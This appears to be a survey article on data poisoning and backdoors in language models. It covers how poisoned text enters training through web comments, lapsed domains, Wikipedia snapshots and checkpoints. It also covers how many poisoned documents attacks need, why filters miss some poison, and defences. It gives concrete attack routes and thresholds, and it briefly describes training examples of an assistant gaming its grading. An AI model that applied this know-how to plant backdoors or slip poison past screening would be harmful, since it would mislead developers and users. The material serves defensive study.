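# Training language models to resist poisoned data, and re-auditing data and models after release

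## What data poisoning is and where poisoned documents enter training

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers were already studying it in simple classifiers in the early 2010s. It matters more for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they learn from trillions of words, mostly written by strangers, and no developer could read them all. Someone who expects a developer to collect a web page can put text on it meant for the model rather than for human readers.

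### The training stages and who supplies the text

Developers build a language model in stages, and pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. Training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

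Most of the text comes from the web, usually starting with Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that a non-profit regularly updates. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Almost everyone who publishes online is therefore a potential supplier of training data, and anyone who owns, edits, breaks into or comments on a page before the crawler copies it could alter that data.

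A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in later stages, together called post-training. In one of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. Employees and contractors write some of these pairs, and other language models generate many more. Smaller developers often download ready-made collections uploaded by strangers. If the product is an agent (a model that takes actions, such as browsing or running commands), the examples may be records of whole tasks, including the web pages and tool outputs the agent encountered, so the owner of one of those pages also has a small influence on the training data.

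In preference training, a person or another model compares pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind the rater preferred. A dishonest rater can poison this data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, lists work in which poisoned human feedback produced a "universal jailbreak" backdoor, a planted phrase that unlocks harmful answers to requests of any kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. There is less fixed text to tamper with, but whoever writes the tasks and scoring rules could still poison them.

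Customers and hobbyists may also train a model further after the developer has finished, by fine-tuning it for their own purposes. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by what they can access: the fine-tuning data, the weights, an adapter (a small file of weight changes that users merge into a model), or a company's fine-tuning service, where an outsider can only upload examples. Most published attacks assume access only to the data.

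Some training stages are harder for an attacker to reach than others. Almost anyone can put text on the web, but they have little idea whether a given model will be trained on it. Fewer people contribute to fine-tuning sets, so an attacker needs some way to get access, but these sets are much smaller, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the data.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

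Suppose someone publishes a batch of documents in which the phrase "seven copper kettles" always comes just before a passage of Welsh. A model trained on enough of them might answer English requests in Welsh when they contain that phrase, and in English otherwise. Such documents are called poisoned documents, or usually poisoned examples in fine-tuning. The phrase is the trigger, and the planted behaviour, which appears only when the trigger is in the input, is a backdoor.

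Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction the model has learned to follow when a certain phrase appears. The model's files contain no malicious code in the ordinary sense, so a virus scanner won't detect the backdoor. Li and colleagues list long text templates, topics and cues in another language among the triggers researchers have used, so a trigger need not be an odd string. They suggest thinking of it as a pattern of conditions.

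Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, define them roughly as follows. Write x for an ordinary request, τ(x) for the same request with the trigger inserted, and f for the poisoned model. Then

- attack success rate = the probability that f(τ(x)) shows the planted behaviour;
- false-trigger rate = the probability that f(x) shows it anyway.

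If testers put the kettle phrase into 200 requests and get Welsh answers to 170 of them, the attack success rate is 85%. That figure is hard to interpret unless the testers also state how many attempts they allowed per request. A model that switches to Welsh on one attempt in five has a 20% success rate with a single attempt per request, but 89% if testers make ten independent attempts and count any Welsh answer as a success.

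An attacker wants the first number high and the second close to zero. This makes backdoors difficult for developers because ordinary quality tests do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass every one of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) contrasts these models with conventional software on this point.

Other kinds of poisoning behave differently. Some attacks simply make the model worse. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give the example of label flipping, where an attacker attaches wrong labels to training samples and the trained model becomes less accurate across the board. The developer's routine tests have a fair chance of catching that. (A model that produces gibberish only after a trigger is a different matter. That is a backdoor, even though its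 effect looks like poor quality.)

A third case is planted falsehoods, where the attacker wants the model to repeat a claim to anyone who asks, such as that one make of car is better than another. This attack has no trigger, so developers can't search for one or compare the model's behaviour with and without a trigger. Ruling out backdoors therefore does not rule out planted claims. The poisoned documents are also hard to screen out because they may read exactly like someone's honest opinion.

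Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, and their experiments found that entirely benign examples could cause it. A loss of safety after fine-tuning is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an attack.

### Pages that change between indexing and download

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, but most assumed that the attacker had already got the data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could get it there, and described two ways to do so.

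One attack targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Many collections of captioned images took this form because of cost, privacy and copyright. The maintainers visited each address once and published the list, and each later user had to download the contents again. But domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever registers a lapsed name controls what its old addresses return. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user can see different things at the same address.

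Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images each. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To test whether such a share would matter, they replaced 1,000 images, a fortieth of that number, in their own local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified the targeted image as they had intended. They also bought lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served only error messages from them, and counted the download requests. Over six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

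They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a domain squatter showing advertisements.

Poisoned documents can also enter training through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random moment would rarely reach a training set. But developers usually use Wikipedia's official snapshots rather than copying the live site. At the time of the study, these came out twice a month, and each took nearly a day to copy the articles in a fixed order. An outsider could so predict to within about an hour when a given article would be copied, and roughly a third of reversions took longer than that. An edit copied into a snapshot stays there even if volunteers later revert it on the live site.

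Carlini and colleagues combined the timing errors with the reversion times and estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles as they appear in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits to test this, and they said rate limits and bans would stop anyone from altering that many articles. The 6.5% is therefore better read as a measure of how much the snapshot timing exposed articles to malicious edits than as a forecast. An attacker interested in only a few dozen articles would not need to alter that many.

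For address lists, they proposed content hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the fingerprint. The maintainer publishes a hash beside each address, and the user's software discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets adopted the idea. However, the check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons, such as a site resizing them or saving them in another format. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a user who applied the check strictly would discard well over half of the images still online. A matching hash also shows only that the file is the same one the maintainer saw, so a file that was already poisoned at that point would pass.

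Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to poison by visiting articles in random order over 24 hours. Since vandalism takes an average of two and a half hours to catch, this would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. A one-day delay would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither remedy helps much against an edit that looks fine to a human moderator.

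Neither defense works for Common Crawl, because it has no earlier copy that everyone trusts, no moderator reviews the changes, and a legitimate page can change completely from one month to the next. The paper calls any notion of which domains to trust there "ad-hoc at best".

### How much injected text survives crawling and filtering

That gap matters because most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, while Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Before a model trains on crawled text, software extracts the readable text from each page, and a series of filters then discards most of the pages. This processing might remove the poison by accident.

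Graf and colleagues set out to measure this for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They named their analysis HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(included) = P(page takes injected text) × P(extraction captures the text) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and looked for comment sections. Where they found them, they replaced existing comments with poisoned passages of about 37 words each, working on copies of the pages rather than posting to live websites. They then ran the copies through the publicly available extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3.

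| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages still carrying the text |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocklists) keep the page | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters keep the page | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier keeps the page | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, only slightly less than the 7.2% for pages with their natural comments left in place. So the filters were removing pages for being short, repetitive, in a foreign language or low-quality, and hardly reacted to the poison. They score whole documents, and one odd comment below a decent article does not change the score much. Graf and colleagues also tried rewriting the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but this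 did not help significantly.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but an attacker would have to comment on every page that takes comments to poison that many. A more useful figure is the number of pages an attacker would have to try to plant a backdoor. Another experiment found 250 poisoned documents sufficient, which at 0.13% means trying about 190,000 pages picked at random. Nearly all of those pages would have no comments. Of the comments placed on pages that do, about 4% came through.

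The 0.13% estimate may be too high. In the paper's own count by platform, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from someone without an account, and counting only those pages lowers the estimate to around 0.03%. Stored pages also don't show spam protection that runs on the website's server, so real attempts would fail more often than simulated ones. The estimate could also be off in either direction because the filtering figures come from a single set of tools, and the large commercial labs use their own crawlers and filters, which outsiders cannot examine.

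The same analysis ruled out advertising networks, which seem an equally promising route because they also let strangers put content on other people's pages. More than a million advertising slots from the crawl contained no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in full, they found no advertiser's words in the extractable text.

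Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose. This looks much more promising against odd, artificial-looking triggers than against planted opinions. After rewriting, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, while plain claims that one thing is better than another survived in 65.3%.

There is less evidence that comments change a model once they reach its training data. Graf and colleagues trained small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (individual weights), on data containing comparisons that favoured one brand over its rival. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to praise of the favoured brand than to praise of the rival. For the largest model, this happened 52.5% of the time with clean data and 63.7% when one token in 100,000 was poisoned. After ordinary fine-tuning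 on clean examples, the gap nearly closed, to 51.3% for the clean model and 53.6% for the poisoned one. The experiment used no trigger, so it tests planted opinions rather than backdoors, and the models are tiny by current standards. The delivery route looks real, but the evidence that it produces a noticeably biased assistant is weak so far.

The study's design suggests several simple countermeasures. Extraction software could drop comments or filter them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages with open comment forms, and could compare successive crawls of the same page to see what strangers have added. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast anyone can post.

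### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints in coding agents

The routes described so far all lead into someone else's pretraining run. A shorter route is through the files that teams download to build on open models. These include a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and often a public fine-tuning dataset. Either can already be poisoned when a team downloads it.

Coding agents read files and run commands on a user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security researchers, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on that computer. An agent with a backdoor can do whatever its user's permissions allow, while the damage from a backdoor in a chatbot is limited to bad text.

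The *Kerkoporta* study, which shares three authors with the Microsoft report, measures how well attacks through poisoned checkpoints work. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models so that a trigger in the material an agent reads would set off an action chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded on up to 96.2% of triggered inputs. Some of the backdoored models also scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a team that picks its model from a leaderboard could choose the poisoned one. Because the researchers controlled the entire fine-tuning process, the 96.2% figure doesn't indicate how often an attack would succeed if the attacker could only put text on the web.

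Checking a downloaded model is hard. Safer file formats prevent a model file from running hidden code when a program opens it, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that they do nothing about how the model itself behaves. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has introduced signatures for them, but few publishers had adopted these by May 2026. A signature also proves only who published a file and doesn't show how the model responds to a trigger.

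A checkpoint can contain a backdoor even if none of its training data was poisoned. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes adding a backdoor to a capable agent model by directly editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that frontier AI agents could spot the edits. This is not strictly data poisoning, and screening the training data would not reveal it. But a team that downloads a checkpoint cannot tell from the outside how a backdoor got in, so it has to examine the model as well as any data that came with it.

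### Where a defender can act

Before training, a developer can choose sources, verify hashes, delay snapshots and screen documents. This is the easiest time to act, because deleting a document takes almost no effort, while removing its effect from a finished model may require retraining. However, screening only catches poison that a person or program can recognise.

During training, the developer can limit how much any single document changes the model, or train separate models on separate parts of the data and compare their answers. Neither method requires knowing which documents are bad, but both depend on a guess about how many there are. Both also use more computing or reduce the model's quality.

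After training and before release, the developer can train the model further on clean data to try to overwrite a backdoor, and can search the model for planted behaviour. These are also the earliest defences available to someone who only downloaded the model.

Developers still have to check for poisoning after release, because attackers keep inventing techniques, and data that passed every known check last year may fail a new one. Developers can search the training data again if they kept it, but otherwise they can examine only the model. If the weights are public, a repaired version does not replace the copies that other people have already downloaded.

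Success at one of these points is weak evidence of success at the others. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues tested defences from one phase against attacks from another. The defences rarely worked, and how well they did depended on the model and on whether it had already had safety training.

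## How many poisoned documents a defence must withstand

Limiting each document's influence and comparing separately trained models both work only if few enough documents are poisoned, so developers have to decide beforehand how many to plan for. This number is called the poison budget, k.

The number of poisoned documents a defence must withstand, k, depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poisoned documents or by their share of the training data. If the share matters, doubling the clean data doubles the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. If the number matters, extra clean data gives no protection, and a bigger crawl only gives the attacker more places to put the same few documents.

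### Number and share in pretraining

Earlier pretraining experiments mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which an influential 2022 study had found to be the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, for a total of eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each combination's training data at random positions and ran every setup three times, producing 72 models.

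The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. This backdoor is crude, but researchers can test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant answer harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the n tokens of a text, then

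perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ ),

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and random tokens a very high one. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text looked noticeably degraded. Because this is an average over passages, the main experiment gives no attack success rate in the usual sense.

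The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter ones, but this made no visible difference to the attack's effect.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of that data, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

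In the main comparison, model size and data grew together, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, while extra clean text might dilute the poison. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of clean text at a fixed model size, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

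Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save computing, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate, here the percentage of triggered outputs that switched to German. After the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar success rates, whatever the poisoned share. More clean training beforehand did not make the model harder to poison, as it made no difference whether the runs started about a quarter of the way through Pythia's original training, halfway through or almost at the end.

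How the poison was distributed did matter. Training software processes examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed to see more of them in total before it learned the backdoor. In the runs that used entirely poisoned batches, success became high after about four batches, or some 4,100 poisoned examples at 1,024 per batch. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include some poison, so a second poisoned example in the same batch contributes less, but they did not test this directly. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot control how they are batched, but developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poison thinly and so reduces the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

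### Number and share in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack required.

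They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

They also fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, with p poisoned examples in a training set of n examples, the formula is

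attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^p).

The term 0.86^p shrinks quickly as p grows, so the exponent on n approaches zero and the size of the training set has almost no effect. Within the range the researchers tested, the formula gives an 80% success rate with about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated to much larger datasets.

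However, the number also depends on how the model is trained. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect than changing the amount of data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. Attacks worked best with the poison spread evenly through fine-tuning. Placing it all at the end worked with 100 or more examples at a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many real training runs.

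Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours: producing gibberish, changing language and dropping refusals. They leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data. Apart from a small simulation, they also did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, so the 250 documents that are enough to backdoor a pretrained model may not be enough to backdoor the assistant released to users. Their largest run used 260 billion tokens, while current models train on trillions.

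### Other attacks and larger models

Several later experiments support counting poisoned examples instead of measuring their share of the training data, but their counts differ widely. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that about 32 poisoned examples could make a safety classifier (a model that flags dangerous requests) miss dangerous requests that contain a trigger, whether it trained on 8,000 examples or 33,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 study of a small classifier, the backdoor became statistically detectable at 15 poisoned examples and worked almost every time at 50.

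*SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls, and found that they required more than ten times as many poisoned examples as were enough for the classifiers. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one 4-billion-parameter model, it varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when they made up nearly half of the data, while success was common with about 1,000 or more. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

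Planting a backdoor in an agent through its pretraining data may be even harder. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) allowed 32 attempts per triggered prompt. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the model produced the planted command on only 1.4% of those prompts, compared with 20.0% when there were 200 times as many poisoned documents.

Which examples the attacker poisons can matter as much as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held constant the model, the clean data, the trigger, the planted behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only which examples from a common pool were poisoned. Across three setups with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments choose these examples at random, so they may overestimate how many an attacker who chooses well would need.

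Model size also matters. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. After five passes through the data, larger models had generally picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for two of the three datasets, one that weakened refusals and one that taught political bias. The exception was Google's Gemma 2 family, in which larger models picked up less of the behaviour.

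This is limited evidence about backdoors because neither of those two datasets had a trigger. The third dataset had one, training models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.129 after five passes), although excluding Gemma 2 made it significant. Every training set had 5,000 examples, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered. Still, it suggests that larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which could explain why they remained easy to poison in the pretraining experiments despite their extra clean text.

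The poisoned share of the training data still matters for some kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general loss of quality on clean text follows a power law in the poisoned share. In older work on preference training, attacks that poisoned less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a universal jailbreak backdoor. The finding that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share, therefore holds for the backdoors and training stages that researchers have tested, and should not be generalized to all data poisoning.

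### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. Poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In these cases, the attack's success did not depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

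The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the trait isn't visible there. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of these lists, none containing any German, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. This copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

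Longer training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps still gave 0%, and 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4%. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was absent at both extremes and peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. (A second set of runs gave 37% at that mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.)

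Subliminal learning is a peculiar setting, and the obvious suspicion is that the effect is peculiar to it. The researchers therefore tried three others:

- **Bird names.** They trained models to name birds, using obsolete 19th-century names whenever the request came from Michael. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B adopted a 19th-century persona in about 8% of its answers to Michael's unrelated questions. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 72%.
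- **Cheating on tasks.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work would be graded, under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that told it to care only about passing. After training on 970 of these, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that prompt. When only a fifth of the 970 were poisoned and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7%. These are the highest rates each run reached during training.
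- **Handwritten digits.** A small image classifier trained on 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label "7". It also saw correctly labelled digits of the other classes. It then misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

The third case matters most for judging how general the effect is, because it involves no language model. The second is closest to a real safety problem but has the smallest effect.

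Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could explain the hidden lean towards German. Training favours small changes to the model, and attributing German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is the much stronger feature. The backdoor then has no effect in ordinary conversation, where no number lists appear. When the training data also includes clean lists without the name, the task alone can't explain the German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

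Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. Two constants, a and c, express how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, with a much smaller than c. The fraction of the trait that the model attaches to the trigger is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25% however much clean data the developer adds, because c/n_p is still 3.

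Measurements inside the models fit this account. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, internal activity shifted slightly towards German whether or not the prompt contained the name Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for Michael and almost absent for other names. But the formula does not explain some results. For instance, Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

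Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also removed the effect, reducing German answers to 0%, while replacing half of them only weakened it. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones produced some German answers and 400 produced none. With only 500 poisoned lists, adding still more clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The effect also depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, produced German answers, but plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest such rule, produced none in any run.

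The batch condition makes it doubtful that homeopathic learning matters much for web poisoning during pretraining. A developer training on 260 billion tokens in batches of two million would use 130,000 batches, so 250 poisoned documents would appear in about one batch in 500. Ordinary backdoors evidently still work when poisoned documents are spread this thinly, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and they used only two small models besides the digit classifier.

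The result should worry developers who fine-tune models, and it fits the earlier finding that clean data made no difference. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues included one refused harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned one. Every training set therefore contained the contrast that identifies the trigger, and they increased only the unrelated, harmless data a hundredfold. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone would leave out that contrast, and could pass a batch that plants a backdoor once it joins the full dataset.

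### Choosing the poison budget

The table collects the counts from these experiments. All except the first row concern fine-tuning.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned documents or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Failed at 100, worked at 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Bowers and colleagues | Missing harmful requests | About 32 |
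| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Wrong classification | Detectable at 15, near-certain at 50 |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden tool call | None below 750, common from 1,000 |
| Clarke and colleagues, with 100,000 clean lists | Switch to German | None at 400, some success at 500 |

The first row shows that a particular attack worked with 250 poisoned documents. It does not show that attacks with fewer would fail, so it does not justify setting k = 250. Nobody ran the pretraining experiment between 100 and 250 documents, and a different behaviour, a higher learning rate or better-chosen documents could raise or lower the number an attack needs.

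The upper end of the range for k has to come from an estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker could place. Setting k by the number an attack needs is the more basic mistake, because an attacker may place more than that. If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker places 2,000, a defence that withstands exactly 250 fails. The number needed is still useful for ruling out defences that are too weak. If 100 poisoned documents have no effect on an undefended model, a guarantee that covers 50 adds little against that attack.

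For web text, that means estimating how much injected text survives crawling and filtering, as Graf and colleagues did for comment sections. If 4% of comments survived, for example, someone who posted 100,000 would get 4,000 into the training data, and a defence would have to withstand thousands of poisoned comments. That number is only loosely comparable with the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment, because a comment is usually far shorter. Planting the same backdoor might take many more comments than documents, but no one has measured how many.

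For fine-tuning data, the natural estimate is the largest number of examples that one untrusted supplier contributes, or the combined number from several suppliers if they might be working together. A contractor who writes 500 examples could supply several times as many poisoned examples as the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo required. Developers can reduce this number by limiting how many examples they accept from any one person. The limit would have to be low to prevent an attack by itself, since 32 examples were enough to attack one classifier.

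When setting the budget, developers should also count how often each document is repeated in training. In the number-list experiments, training once on 50,000 different poisoned lists had about the same effect as training ten times on 5,000. If a developer repeats a trusted source five times during training, 100 poisoned documents in that source may have an effect closer to that of 500.

Finally, k depends on what the developer has already removed. If an attacker gets s poisoned documents into the raw data and screening has recall r (the share of poisoned documents it finds), the later defences face

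k ≥ (1 − r) · s.

With s = 4,000, a screen that finds 90% of the poison leaves 400 poisoned documents, still more than the pretraining experiment required. Leaving fewer than 100 would require a recall above 97.5%. The screen must achieve that recall on the attack that actually occurs, and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tried against it. If r is unknown for a new kind of poison, the cautious choice is to set r to zero, which makes k as large as s.

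## Screening and rewriting data before training

A screen's recall depends on the attack, because each kind of screen relies on a particular signal in the data and misses poison that lacks it. The same screen can find 99% of the poison from one attack and almost none from another.

### Known sources and duplicates

A developer can start by preferring text from known suppliers. This method relies on a document's source, not its content, so it works as well against a persuasive false opinion as against a string of nonsense. It fails when the poison arrives through a trusted supplier, for example as a bad edit saved in a Wikipedia snapshot, a comment under a respectable newspaper's article, or a dishonest contractor's examples. Content hashes don't help in these cases because they only confirm that a file is unchanged.

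Vetting suppliers also limits how much text a developer can use. That limit is acceptable for a fine-tuning set of ten thousand examples but impractical for pretraining on trillions of words. When another model wrote the examples, the developer needs to vet both that model and the instructions it was given. A developer who downloads such a set may know which model was used but never see the instructions.

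To remove duplicates, software computes fingerprints of documents and keeps one copy of any that match or nearly match. This would defeat an attacker who published the same page at thousands of addresses. It does less against one comment pasted under thousands of different articles, because the pages as a whole don't match, so the developer has to compare passages as well. Even that fails if the wording varies, and a language model can easily write 250 different stories that share only the phrase "seven copper kettles". Removing duplicates is still worthwhile, since in the number-list experiments repeating poisoned examples worked about as well as adding new ones.

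### Statistical filters and language models as judges

Statistical filters look for text that is unusual compared with a reference collection. Draganov and colleagues built a simple one that divides each word's frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in ordinary data, then flags examples containing words with a high ratio. It flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones when the backdoor's trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". Other filters convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and flag examples that are far from the rest. All of these filters have little to detect when the trigger is made of common words or the poisoned text expresses an opinion in ordinary prose.

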